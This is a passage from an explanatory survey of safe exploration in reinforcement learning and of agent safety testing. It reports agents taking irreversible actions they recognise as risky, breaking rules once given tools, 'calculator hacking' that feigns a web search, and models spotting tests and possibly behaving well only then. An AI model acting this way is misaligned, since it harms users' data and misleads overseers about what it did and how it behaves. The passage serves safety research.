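The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, and the mentor does not have to recognise it. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, the designers must set β to 99.99995 per cent to guarantee a 95 per cent chance that the agent is never the first to cause E. The agent must then take into account worlds it considers almost impossible. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise w considerably.

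The agent also avoids harmless or good events that have never happened before, until the mentor causes them. It can still do better than the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, a mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Nobody can do the calculations this agent requires, except for very simple collections of worlds.

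Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) produce the same caution more simply in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large negative reward that it never receives. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it expects little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. When the value it predicts for its own plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until that value recovers. Mentors also take over at random for long stretches so the agent can learn from them.

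They prove that no simple event happens for the first time through the agent's own choice, where "simple" means that a short computer program could detect it. They also give a rate for how often the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor, which Cohen and Hutter could not. Over T steps, the number of such steps grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), or about 10,000 steps in a million if the constants are 1.

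The mentor's workload is heavier than this suggests. Around the millionth step, with the paper's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor takes over at random about once every 100 steps that the agent controls, and each takeover lasts about 230 steps. A mentor is therefore in control about 70 per cent of the time. Around the billionth step, the share is still about a quarter. Few people could do this much supervision, though a trusted computer policy could.

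### An instructor that only rescues

The mentors described so far must know what to do in the agent's place. But parents who can't ride a bicycle can still teach a child to ride one, because they only need to catch the child. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to an automatic instructor with a library of interventions. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a way of returning the learner to a safe state. The instructor does not need to know the learner's reward, how to do the task or how the environment works.

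Their condition for safe learning is that every harmful state is a trigger state and that the learner cannot reach a harmful state in one step from outside the trigger states. The instructor then always intervenes before the learner reaches a harmful state. The instructor also limits how often a learner may need rescue, since a policy that relies on rescue would fail once the instructor was gone.

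In a simulated frozen lake, the type of rescue affected how much learners learned. Learners sent back to the start after every rescue explored too little to reach the goal. Learners sent back only one step reached it, but they improved only up to a point, because the rescues let them recover from mistakes that would be final without an instructor. The instructor learned from 30 successive learners to begin with one-step rescues and later switch to sending the learner back to the start.

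In a second task, learners had to land a simulated spacecraft on rough ground with one flat pad. An intervention took effect when the craft tilted too far or fell too fast over the pad, or strayed outside a funnel-shaped region above it.

| Training | Failures during training, average per learner | Successful landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No instructor | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
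| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Learned sequence (narrow, then wide) | 1.6 | 88.4% |

The instructor prevented nearly all the harm and reduced the learners' skill very little. Some failures still occurred because these interventions did not fully meet the condition. The same sequence also worked for learners with noisy sensors, which failed about 3 times in training instead of about 1,650.

The designers of the library had to supply the knowledge of danger by drawing the funnels and setting the limits on tilt and speed. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that designing an intervention may require approximate knowledge of how the system behaves near the danger. This is much less than a full model, and engineers already have it for some machines, such as aircraft with stall prevention.

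### When the supervisor falls short

A supervisor may not know what is dangerous. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing catastrophes that a person can see coming and prevent at the last moment. Many catastrophes have to be prevented earlier. When a Pong player loses a point, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames before, so an overseer who waits for visible danger would step in too late.

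Cohen and Hutter reply that people can often avoid a disaster they would not recognise. An engineer who has never thought about a particular chain of failures may still never do anything unusual enough to set it off. An agent that leaves every new kind of event to the mentor benefits from this, and Ebtekar and Cohen likewise require only that a mentor knows a safe action. This is a good answer for agents that stay close to what people already do, but a weaker one for agents that get into situations people never enter, where the mentor's habits may not show what is safe.

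All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so a careless mentor produces an agent that is almost as careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no possible mentor for an application would be safe almost all the time, it may be better not to build that application.

The supervisor may also be too slow. In the theorems, the mentor answers before the round ends. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human judgement takes at least about a tenth of a second, and in practice their own judgements took 0.8 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 22 metres in that time. They could slow a game down to allow for the delay, which isn't possible with motorway traffic. They suggest that an agent could postpone a suspicious action until a person has judged it. This works when waiting is safe, as it is for a parked rover, but not for a car that would have to stop in traffic.

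Liaw and Plaut doubt that each of a growing number of AI systems can have its own human supervisor, so their agent abstains instead of asking for help. It learns nothing from the rounds in which it abstains.

The theorems guarantee that the agent asks questions in a shrinking share of rounds, but the total number of questions keeps growing. For states described by one number, with constants set to 1, the agent asks roughly 32,000 questions in a million rounds. At 0.8 seconds each, answering them takes seven hours. In a billion rounds it asks 5.6 million, which would take a person 52 days of nonstop answering. A trained substitute such as the Blocker can take over much of this work, but it may fail in situations its training did not include.

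The most serious objection is that an agent that asks for help must know when it needs it. A person who watches every action can step in without being asked, but a mentor who waits for questions relies on the agent to recognize when to ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that nobody yet knows how to build one. The pessimistic agents do not need distances, but they need a set of possible worlds that includes the true one, and calculations that are feasible only in simple cases.

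A distance rule might have caught the trick in Road Runner, because the top corner of the screen looked different from where the overseers had watched the agent play. The rule cannot catch a difference that the agent's description of its situation leaves out. A rover that records only steepness would climb an icy slope of familiar steepness without asking its mentor, even if the mentor knows about the ice.

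## Learning from harm that happened elsewhere

A mentor can warn an agent only while the mentor is there to answer. The agent can learn much of what people know about danger before it starts work, by crashing in a simulator or by learning from other machines' records, careful people's habits or written rules. Claim (2) is therefore false, because the agent can learn about an action without taking it in the real setting. But somebody still had to experience, simulate or foresee the harm, and what they learned has to apply where the agent will work.

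### Practising where violations are allowed

*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) gives the example of rescue workers who save people from freezing water. On a real mission they can stay in for at most three minutes before hypothermia sets in. In training they can use warmer water, where 15 minutes is safe, and gradually get faster until they need only three.

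A small simulated test shows why the easier start helps. An agent had to cross a river five squares wide and could spend at most five steps in the water. Two standard algorithms that trained under this limit from the beginning learned to stay where they were. When the limit started higher and fell gradually to five, both learned to cross.

If the practice takes place in the real world, its cost matters too. Suppose the limit falls steadily from d_t to d_d over B training runs. Apart from an allowance for the algorithm's own errors, the total cost that the schedule permits is

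$$\frac{B\,(d_t+d_d)}{2}.$$

Over 1,000 sessions, a limit that falls from 15 minutes to three adds up to 9,000 minutes in the water, compared with 3,000 under the strict three-minute limit. The extra minutes are harmless because the water is warm. Shperberg and colleagues recommend the approach only where there is a safe training period or an accurate simulator. The instructors get the three-minute limit from what doctors already know about hypothermia, so the workers don't discover it by practising.

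An agent can practise avoiding harm before it has a task. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy called the safe guide in a controlled environment where violations are allowed. The guide receives costs and a bonus for exploring, but no task reward. In the target environment, a new policy, the student, learns the actual task. The student acts at the start of each run, and if it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the run ends. The student also earns extra reward for choosing actions the guide would choose, and this bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer.

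The safety theorem has a short proof. If the guide's expected cost is the same in training as in reality, and the harm budget in training is no higher than the real one, then a guide that stays within its budget in training also does so in reality. Nearly all the difficulty is in making the expected costs equal.

In three simulated navigation tasks, this method kept the average cost within the budget throughout the student's training. The only other method that did so had an expert already trained on the same task. When the student collected all the data, it exceeded the budget early on. Continuing to train a pretrained agent on the new task was not safe either. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe and successful policy.

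Yang and colleagues leave the guide's own violations out of their results, because those violations happened where they are allowed. The guide also takes over only after the first violation in a run. That is soon enough for a robot that has strayed into a penalty zone, but too late for a rover that has fallen into a crater.

### When the simulator is wrong

Simulators are never exact, so engineers often train an agent in many versions of a simulator at once, with different values for quantities such as mass and friction. This is called domain randomisation. The agent has to keep its unsafe behaviour within a set limit on average across all the versions.

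As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tried this with a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Both stayed within the budget in simulation and far exceeded it in reality. The researchers prove a bound that explains how this can happen:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D .$$

Here C_real and C_sim are the expected costs of the policy π in reality and in simulation. L_C is a Lipschitz constant that limits how quickly the real future cost changes between similar states. D̄ is the average error in the simulators' predictions of the next state, over the situations the policy gets into.

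With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 99 times L_C. Suppose L_C is 1, the budget is 25 and the policy's simulated cost is 20. The bound then guarantees safety only if D̄ is at most about 0.05. A small error at each step can use up the whole margin because each error affects all later steps.

The original problem remains, because the bound uses L_C and D̄, which both depend on the real machine. As and colleagues acknowledge that these can be estimated only with data from the real system, so an agent would have to act there to find out whether it was safe to do so.

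The SPiDR method uses a substitute that needs only simulators. At each training step, it runs the chosen action through several simulators with different settings and measures how much their predictions of the next state vary. It multiplies this variation by a number λ and adds the result to the cost. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ widely, such as a stumble.

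SPiDR kept both real machines within their budgets. The race car also did its task better than with ordinary domain randomisation, which often made it overshoot the target. The four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling, whereas with a rival method designed for uncertain physics it followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. Each car policy had only five trials and each walking policy only ten. A policy that falls one time in four has about a 6 per cent chance of getting through ten trials without a fall.

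Disagreement between simulators is a useful warning only about things that differ between them. Suppose a rover trains in simulators whose friction coefficients range from 0.4 to 0.8. The rover slides when the coefficient is below the tangent of the slope's angle. On a 25-degree slope, where the tangent is 0.47, it slides in some simulators and holds in others, so SPiDR adds a penalty. On a 15-degree slope, where the tangent is 0.27, it holds in all of them, so the penalty is essentially zero, however large λ is. But if the real 15-degree slope is icy, with a coefficient of 0.1, the rover would slide. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming a limit on how much reality differs from the simulators.

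A simulator can therefore give the agent a good start, and As and colleagues suggest combining it with safe exploration on the real machine. SOOPER does this, starting from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data.

### Records of other people's accidents

Recorded runs come from a real system, so they avoid the simulator's errors. In offline learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and takes no actions until training is over. It can learn from the records which states led to harm, and from which states harm was inevitable.

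Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November, use records to estimate the viability kernel, the set of states from which an agent can stay safe forever. The toy spaceship described earlier shows how their method, MoViL, works:

1. Start with every height at which the ship has not crashed, which gives heights 1 to 4.
2. Remove any height from which no action leads to a height still on the list. From height 4 the ship can only fall to the ground, so 4 goes.
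3. Repeat until the list stops changing. At height 3 one action keeps the ship in the air, so heights 1 to 3 remain.

Without a complete description of the game, a neural network has to estimate from records which states belong on the list. In each round, it estimates how often the recorded actions from a state led, without a violation, to a state still on the list. MoViL normally removes the state if this share is below 10 per cent. A later round can still remove a state kept by mistake, but a state removed by mistake never comes back and may cause others to be removed. MoViL therefore also keeps any recorded state from which the run continued safely for long enough.

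One test of MoViL used 200,000 recorded moves of a simulated car that travels at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. Compared with a numerical solution, MoViL labelled 0.42 per cent of the doomed states as safe and 0.62 per cent of the safe states as doomed. FISOR, an earlier offline method, labelled no doomed states as safe but labelled 5.5 per cent of the safe states as doomed. MoViL was more accurate overall, but FISOR's errors are preferable if a single violation would be catastrophic.

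They also tested complete policies on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks with a cost limit of 10 per run. MoViL met the limit on every task and had the lowest average costs of the seven methods compared, about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks.

The knowledge of harm came from recorded violations. In the car experiment, many recorded runs started close to the obstacle, with the steering chosen at random or turned all the way. To produce similar records, a fleet of real cars would have had to do the same or have accidents during ordinary driving.

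The records must also include enough safe behaviour. Wang and Zhang prove that MoViL recovers a safe set if, from each state in it, the recorded behaviour had at least a minimum chance of choosing an action that stayed inside. If the recorded drivers hardly ever braked at a certain bend, the method may wrongly classify the bend as too dangerous to enter. The agent would then lose some reward but do no harm. The theorem also assumes that the network's errors are small everywhere on the list, including places that no recorded run visited, and an error there could be harmful.

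### Records without accidents

Careful operators leave records that contain no violations, which makes the records less useful for learning about danger. If every recorded move ends safely, MoViL would remove no states and so would classify all of them as safe.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026) describes robots whose operators stop them whenever they are about to hit something. The record of a stopped run ends with the robot moving quickly towards an obstacle but not hitting it. Nothing in the data distinguishes this state from a safe one, although the robot would have crashed if nobody had stopped it.

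Their method, PROCO, gets the missing knowledge from a written description of the constraint. It works as follows:

1. It trains a group of neural networks on the safe records to predict what each action does.
2. A language model turns the description into a cost function, with instructions to be more cautious than the description requires. For example, it might also count positions close to an obstacle as unsafe.
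3. PROCO checks this function on 100 examples of real violations, all of which it must mark as unsafe. It also checks what share of the safe records the function marks as unsafe. If the function fails either check, the language model revises it.
4. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates short runs with the trained networks and keeps those that break the constraint. It uses them to learn which states lead to violations.

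The extra caution in step 2 compensates for errors in the networks' predictions. These errors build up with every simulated step, so a violation ten steps away is harder to predict than one two steps away. If the cost function counts a wider area as unsafe, the doomed states are fewer steps from a violation. Xue and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the danger value that PROCO learns for a doomed state. If harmless states score −1 and violations score 1, and a violation is certain after t steps, the limit is

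$$-(1-\gamma^{t})+\gamma^{t}-\gamma^{t}\,t\,K\delta ,$$

where δ is the prediction error per step and K limits how much such an error can change the score. A positive value marks a state as doomed. With γ = 0.99 and Kδ = 0.1, the limit is 0.43 for a violation five steps away, so PROCO must recognise the danger. For a violation 15 steps away it is −0.57, so the theorem no longer guarantees that.

PROCO was added to three existing offline methods and tested on 17 simulated tasks, using records with every violation deleted. A policy counted as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per run, a limit the table shows as 1.

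| Existing method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average cost, alone | Average cost, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The written description greatly improved safety, but rewards fell by half or more. Even the best combination averaged a safety cost of 6 per run, when the aim was zero.

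The test was also easier than learning from truly careful operators. The records came from agents that had broken the constraint, so after the deletions they still contained many moments just before a violation. Operators who kept well away from obstacles would have given the networks less data about what happens near danger. PROCO also needed its 100 examples of violations. Without the checks in step 3, safety was poor.

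The language model here only translates the constraint and does not act as the agent. The person who wrote the description supplied the knowledge of what is unsafe. If the description covers collisions but not overheating, PROCO will simulate collisions and learn nothing about overheating.

### Inferring danger from a detour

People often avoid dangers they would not think to write down. An agent can sometimes infer these dangers from the effort people make to avoid them.

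Suppose a demonstrator carries a box across a storeroom by a path of length 10, although a path of length 6 exists. If the demonstrator always takes the shortest permitted path, then the path of length 6 and every other possible path shorter than 10 must pass through somewhere forbidden.

The detour shows only that some part of the shorter path is forbidden. Suppose that path crosses five squares, A to E, between the start and the goal. Since each square may be permitted or forbidden, there are 32 possibilities, and the detour rules out only the one in which all five are permitted. If another demonstration crosses A and B, those squares are safe and at least one of C, D and E is forbidden, which leaves seven possibilities. If a third demonstration crosses D and E, the robot can infer that C is forbidden, although no demonstration entered it.

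*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. For each demonstration, the algorithm generates more efficient paths that the demonstrator could have taken. It then searches for maps of the forbidden region that permit every demonstrated path and forbid at least one point on every more efficient one. A more efficient path is most informative when it differs from the demonstration at only one point, because that point must then be forbidden.

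They tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. At the start, about 33.6 million maps were possible. The table shows how many remained after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Maps left, using only the demonstrated paths | Maps left, using the cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the paths that nobody took had narrowed the possible maps from 256 to 3. No further demonstration could distinguish the last three, because they differed in two squares and no path better than the demonstrated ones went through just one of those squares.

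The method also has a more general limit. To prove that a point is forbidden, the algorithm needs a path that the demonstrator would otherwise have preferred, and on which every other point is known to be safe. Chou and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator moves at most one metre per step, the algorithm can be certain only about points within one metre of the forbidden region's edge. If the algorithm could learn the whole edge, this would be enough to keep out a robot that takes steps of the same length. But a demonstrator who walks along a long straight wall is already taking the shortest path, so the walk reveals nothing about the wall.

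The algorithm must know how the demonstrator moves and what they are trying to minimise. If the demonstrator took a longer path to collect a tool, a safe shorter path would look forbidden. People also don't always find the shortest path. If their paths may be up to 25 per cent longer than necessary, the algorithm can infer from a path of length 10 only that paths shorter than 10/1.25 = 8 are forbidden, which still includes the path of length 6. If their paths may be twice as long as necessary, the limit falls to 5, and the algorithm can no longer infer that the path of length 6 is unsafe.

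Chou and colleagues also tried the method with people steering a car around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. They treated paths with less than 90 per cent of the demonstrated path's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability of being unsafe fell as the cost rose. If the demonstrated path had a cost of 10, for example, an alternative with a cost of 9.5 would have a 50 per cent probability of being unsafe. As they expected, the resulting map had larger errors than in their other experiments.

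### Asking people which run was worse

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge how safely a robot did it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (March 2026), Li, Ruan and Geng learn a cost function from such judgements. For each pair of runs, the data include which run was better and whether each run was safe.

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each run an estimated cost C and assumes that the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

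$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,C_1-C_2}}.$$

If the estimated cost of run 2 is 5 higher than that of run 1, this probability is 99.3 per cent, and if it is 100 higher, the probability is practically 100 per cent. Both estimates fit the comparison almost equally well, so the model learns which run is worse but very little about how much worse.

A model can rank runs correctly by harm and still underestimate the average when a few runs go very badly, for instance because a robot that hits one obstacle then bumps into several others. Suppose a policy's harm score is 10 in nine runs out of ten and 200 in the other. The average is 29, above a limit of 25. A model that predicts 30 for the bad run and 10 for the rest ranks all ten correctly, but its predicted average is 12, so the policy appears safe.

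Li and colleagues correct for this by pushing the estimated cost of every unsafe run above the limit by a margin. Policies trained with the standard model exceeded the true limit in five of six simulated robot tasks. With the margin, the average cost stayed within the limit in all six. In the hardest task, where the limit was 40, the average cost was 37.5 with the margin and 50.8 with the standard model. Another method based on comparisons averaged only 4.3 there, but it was so cautious that its reward was negative. Doubling the margin also made the new method too cautious.

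In the robot experiments, a program answered 20,000 questions in place of people, using the true costs and making no mistakes. A person taking ten seconds per question would need about 56 hours and would get some answers wrong. Most of the questions were about runs that another agent had already performed, including unsafe ones. The method saves people from writing down the constraint, but somebody or something still has to produce unsafe runs for them to judge.

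### Dangers that none of these sources contain

Suppose a 300-kilogram robot starts work in a warehouse where one floor panel can hold 200 kilograms. People walk over the panel every day, and the records contain no accidents there. The simulators treat the floor as rigid, and the written rules mention only collisions. Each source may be accurate about the dangers it covers, but none covers this one, because nobody has encountered it, simulated it or had a reason to avoid it.

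The demonstrations are misleading. An algorithm such as Chou's marks every square a demonstrator crosses as safe, so it will mark the weak panel as safe for the robot too. The more often people walk across the panel, the stronger the evidence appears. The algorithm could avoid this mistake only if its designers had included weight in the description of the danger.

As in the Heaven-or-Hell problem, the agent cannot tell this warehouse from one where the panel holds 400 kilograms until it drives onto the panel.

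## What language-model agents already know about harm

The warehouse robot could not learn about the weak floor panel from anyone because nobody had encountered that danger. But most everyday dangers have already hurt somebody, and people have written about them. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, including accident reports, safety manuals and complaints about lost files. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools that run commands, send emails, edit files or make payments. The agent can explain that a certain command erases a whole disk, even though it has never erased one.

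Claim (1), that the agent does not know at the start which actions are harmful, is therefore false for a great many actions. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart until it acts. A language-model agent may be able to tell them apart from the start, because somebody who took the bad action described the result. As with recorded runs, other people suffered the harm, but nobody has to turn the description into a cost function before the agent can use it.

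However, a written warning describes a kind of action, so the agent has to recognise that its next step is of that kind and then choose something else. SafeOpt guarantees that choice by only letting its agent pick settings inside the safe set. Nothing similar forces a language model to act on what it knows.

### Naming a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured how much of this knowledge affects what agents do. They ran several agents in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model plays the part of the tools, and kept 328 distinct runs in which an agent did something risky. They turned each run into three tests:

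- **Knowledge:** The model reads a short description and says whether the action is risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
- **Identification:** The model judges the full run, with the actual instructions, commands and outputs.
- **Execution:** The model takes over just before the risky action and decides what to do. It passes only if another language model gives its choice the highest safety score.

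| Test | Pass rates of the models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Above 98% | Above 98% |
| Identification | 60.3% to 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Execution | 4.8% to 25.6% | 13.3% |

The top row overstates how well the models know what is risky, and the bottom row overstates how often they act unsafely. In the knowledge and identification tests the right answer was always "yes", so a model that called everything risky would have got full marks. In the execution test, every run began at a point where some agent had already gone wrong, so 13 per cent is not how often these models behave safely in ordinary work. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But these limitations don't easily explain the fall from 78 to 13 per cent, because the models took risks in the same situations that they mostly recognised as risky when they were observers. The gap between identification and execution was no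 smaller in more capable models, or in a model that reasons at length before answering.

Agents can break rules that they follow when they can only write replies, which suggests that an unstated rule is not always the cause. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) kept the rules and prompts the same and changed only whether the model could act. Two models handled 1,500 generated scenarios in a simulated financial system, where each transaction either broke a rule or did not. Both models complied every time when they could only write replies, but broke the rules in up to 85 per cent of cases when they had tools to execute transactions. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, describes the same kind of mismatch as a "knowledge-action gap".

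Tang and colleagues narrowed the gap without teaching the models anything new about harm. Their system first rewrote the situation as a short general description, like those in the knowledge test. The same model that ran the agent then checked each proposed action before the agent took it. If an action failed the check, the agent had to propose another, up to a limited number of attempts. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14 per cent to 69 per cent. Adding safety instructions to the prompt, without these steps, raised it to 45 per cent.

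So the models already had much of the knowledge they needed, and a separate check made them use it. The check is limited by the model that runs it, though, and in almost a third of the runs the agent still did something that wasn't fully safe. A checker built from the same model will also tend to miss dangers the model doesn't know about.

### Foreseeing what cannot be undone

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with an agent deleting a record, submitting a form, sending a message or completing a payment, which may have consequences whatever the agent does next. An early mistake of this kind also limits which corrections are possible later.

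To foresee the result of a deletion, an agent must know what deleting does, which it can learn from text. It must also know what this particular folder contains and who needs it, which depends on the system in front of it. Software agents have an advantage over the rover because they can often check without changing anything, for example by listing a folder's contents or searching for every record that matches a name. Claim (2) is then also false, provided that the agent checks first.

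Language-model agents often act without checking whether their information is complete. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a tool returned only part of its results, so the agents could overlook a second item that also matched the user's request. Twelve agents went ahead anyway, and eleven of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they had acted. An agent built on the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63 per cent of the runs where it acted, but by then it had already made an irreversible cancellation. It could have safely looked for the other match before cancelling.

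Agents were more careful when the output showed them the obstacle. The same study tested items that something else depended on. Of 27 agents that normally went ahead when nothing stood in the way, 15 went ahead in at most a quarter of runs when they could see the dependent item. Agents stopped about as often when they saw only a count of dependent items as when they saw a full list.

A wrong step may also look like a success. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied commands and file edits that go wrong without producing an error. In one common format, the agent specifies the line to change by its number. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, these edits corrupted 99.1 per cent of files. An agent cannot learn from such mistakes through its tools' responses.

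Althoubi's remedy is an ordinary program that examines a command before it runs. It checks the grammar, whether the tool exists, and whether the tool accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half of all errors with no false alarms. But the program checks only whether a command is valid, so it would pass a valid command to delete the wrong folder.

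An agent can also rehearse a plan before carrying it out. *Gecko* (2026) has a language model try plans on simulated tools, then passes a plan that works to the agent with the real tools. It builds the simulated tools from formal descriptions of what each real tool accepts and returns, so a rehearsal can show that a command would fail, but not that a folder holds somebody's only copy of a contract.

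The accuracy of such previews depends on how well a language model can predict what an action will do. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests this by giving a model the current state of a system and an action, then asking it to predict the next state and the tool's output. A program checks the prediction against the true result, so the test does not rely on a second language model to grade the answer.

### Dangers that text leaves out

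Suppose a company keeps its only copy of last year's payroll in a folder called "temp". An agent that has to free up disk space will probably delete the folder, because nearly everything written about such folders describes their contents as disposable. The more of this text it has read, the more confident it will be. If the agent opens the folder first, it may recognise the payroll, but it still has to find out whether another copy exists.

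Some of what matters may not be recorded on the system. For example, the staff may never restart a certain server on the last day of the month because the invoices go out then, and nobody has written this down because they all know it. The agent can't distinguish this company from one where a restart on that day is harmless, so it faces the Heaven-or-Hell problem again unless it asks somebody.

New dangers are missing because no one has yet had an accident that others could describe. The tool may have come out last week, for example, or nobody may have ever combined two particular tools. A model may infer the danger from similar cases, but it then assumes, as SafeOpt does, that similar actions have similar effects, and it has no Lipschitz constant to limit how far the inference can extend.

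General knowledge may still be right nearly all the time. If it is right about 999 of every 1,000 deletions, an agent that makes 10,000 deletions will destroy about ten things that somebody needed. That error rate is acceptable for a cleanup tool with backups, but not for an agent working on hospital records without them.

### Testing with pretend tools

An agent's developers can look for such mistakes in an environment where they harm nobody. Simulators provide this for robots, but a software agent may use hundreds of different tools, and engineers would have to build an imitation of each one. Ruan and colleagues avoided most of that work in 2023 with ToolEmu, in which the language model GPT-4 reads a description of a tool and makes up a plausible response to each request instead of running the tool.

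Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compare ToolEmu with 39 other safety tests and several related projects. ToolEmu covers 311 tools in 144 test cases. A test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours to set up and run one with real tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9 per cent of cases. Human reviewers judged 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real risks.

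So nearly a third of the alarms were false. This figure doesn't show how many real dangers ToolEmu missed, since the people examined only the failures it had found. The failure rate also doesn't predict how often agents will fail in real use. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu has a mode that deliberately sets up difficult situations to make failure more likely. The SafeSearch researchers also warn that their simulated failure rates should not be read as estimates of how often agents fail in the real world.

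A simulated tool can also hide a failure. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four faults in its own test environment. In one, when an agent misspelled a field name, the environment ignored the filter and returned the whole database, so the agent wrongly believed it had narrowed its search. Another fault put some records out of the agent's reach, which made it impossible for the agent to stray beyond its instructions, the behavior the researchers wanted to study. No failing test revealed this fault, and the researchers found it only by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent. They discarded 51 runs because of such faults.

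Simulated people cause similar problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models played an online shop's customers. Replacing one simulated customer with another changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Compared with real customers in four countries, the simulated ones made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones.

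Other tests use real tools inside a closed environment. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) has 356 such tasks, with a working command line, web browser and messaging program. Li and colleagues report that even harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 per cent of the tasks where a safety problem could arise. They also ran twelve models on four safety tests and found no sign that the tests ranked the models in the same order, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The four tests cover different risks, so each may be accurate about its own, but a good score on one is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

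The best evidence on whether simulation can predict how a model will behave in real use comes from OpenAI, which can compare its predictions with what its models later do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real use after the new model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

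The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that rates would stay the same. It was more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it got the direction right 84 per cent of the time.

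The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

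Tools are the hardest part to imitate. In one test, a language model compared two runs, one with real tools and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 per cent, almost exactly chance, when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood on the day, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to the network. A simulation can therefore be realistic, but it needs detailed records of the system where the agent will work. Williams and colleagues point out that running an unreleased model on the live system instead could cause the harm they were trying to forecast.

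This method will probably miss very rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

An agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test, and it may then be careful only while the test lasts. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. With conversations taken from real use, signs that the model suspected a test were within a factor of 2.6 of their normal level.

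### Limits imposed from outside

Agents may not act on what they know, and tests may not catch this failure, so developers also set conservative defaults that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Isolation limits what an agent's actions can affect. For example, an agent that deletes every file it can find in a sandbox destroys only copies. Required approval stops the agent before certain actions until a person agrees, so that person acts as a mentor without the agent having to remember to ask.

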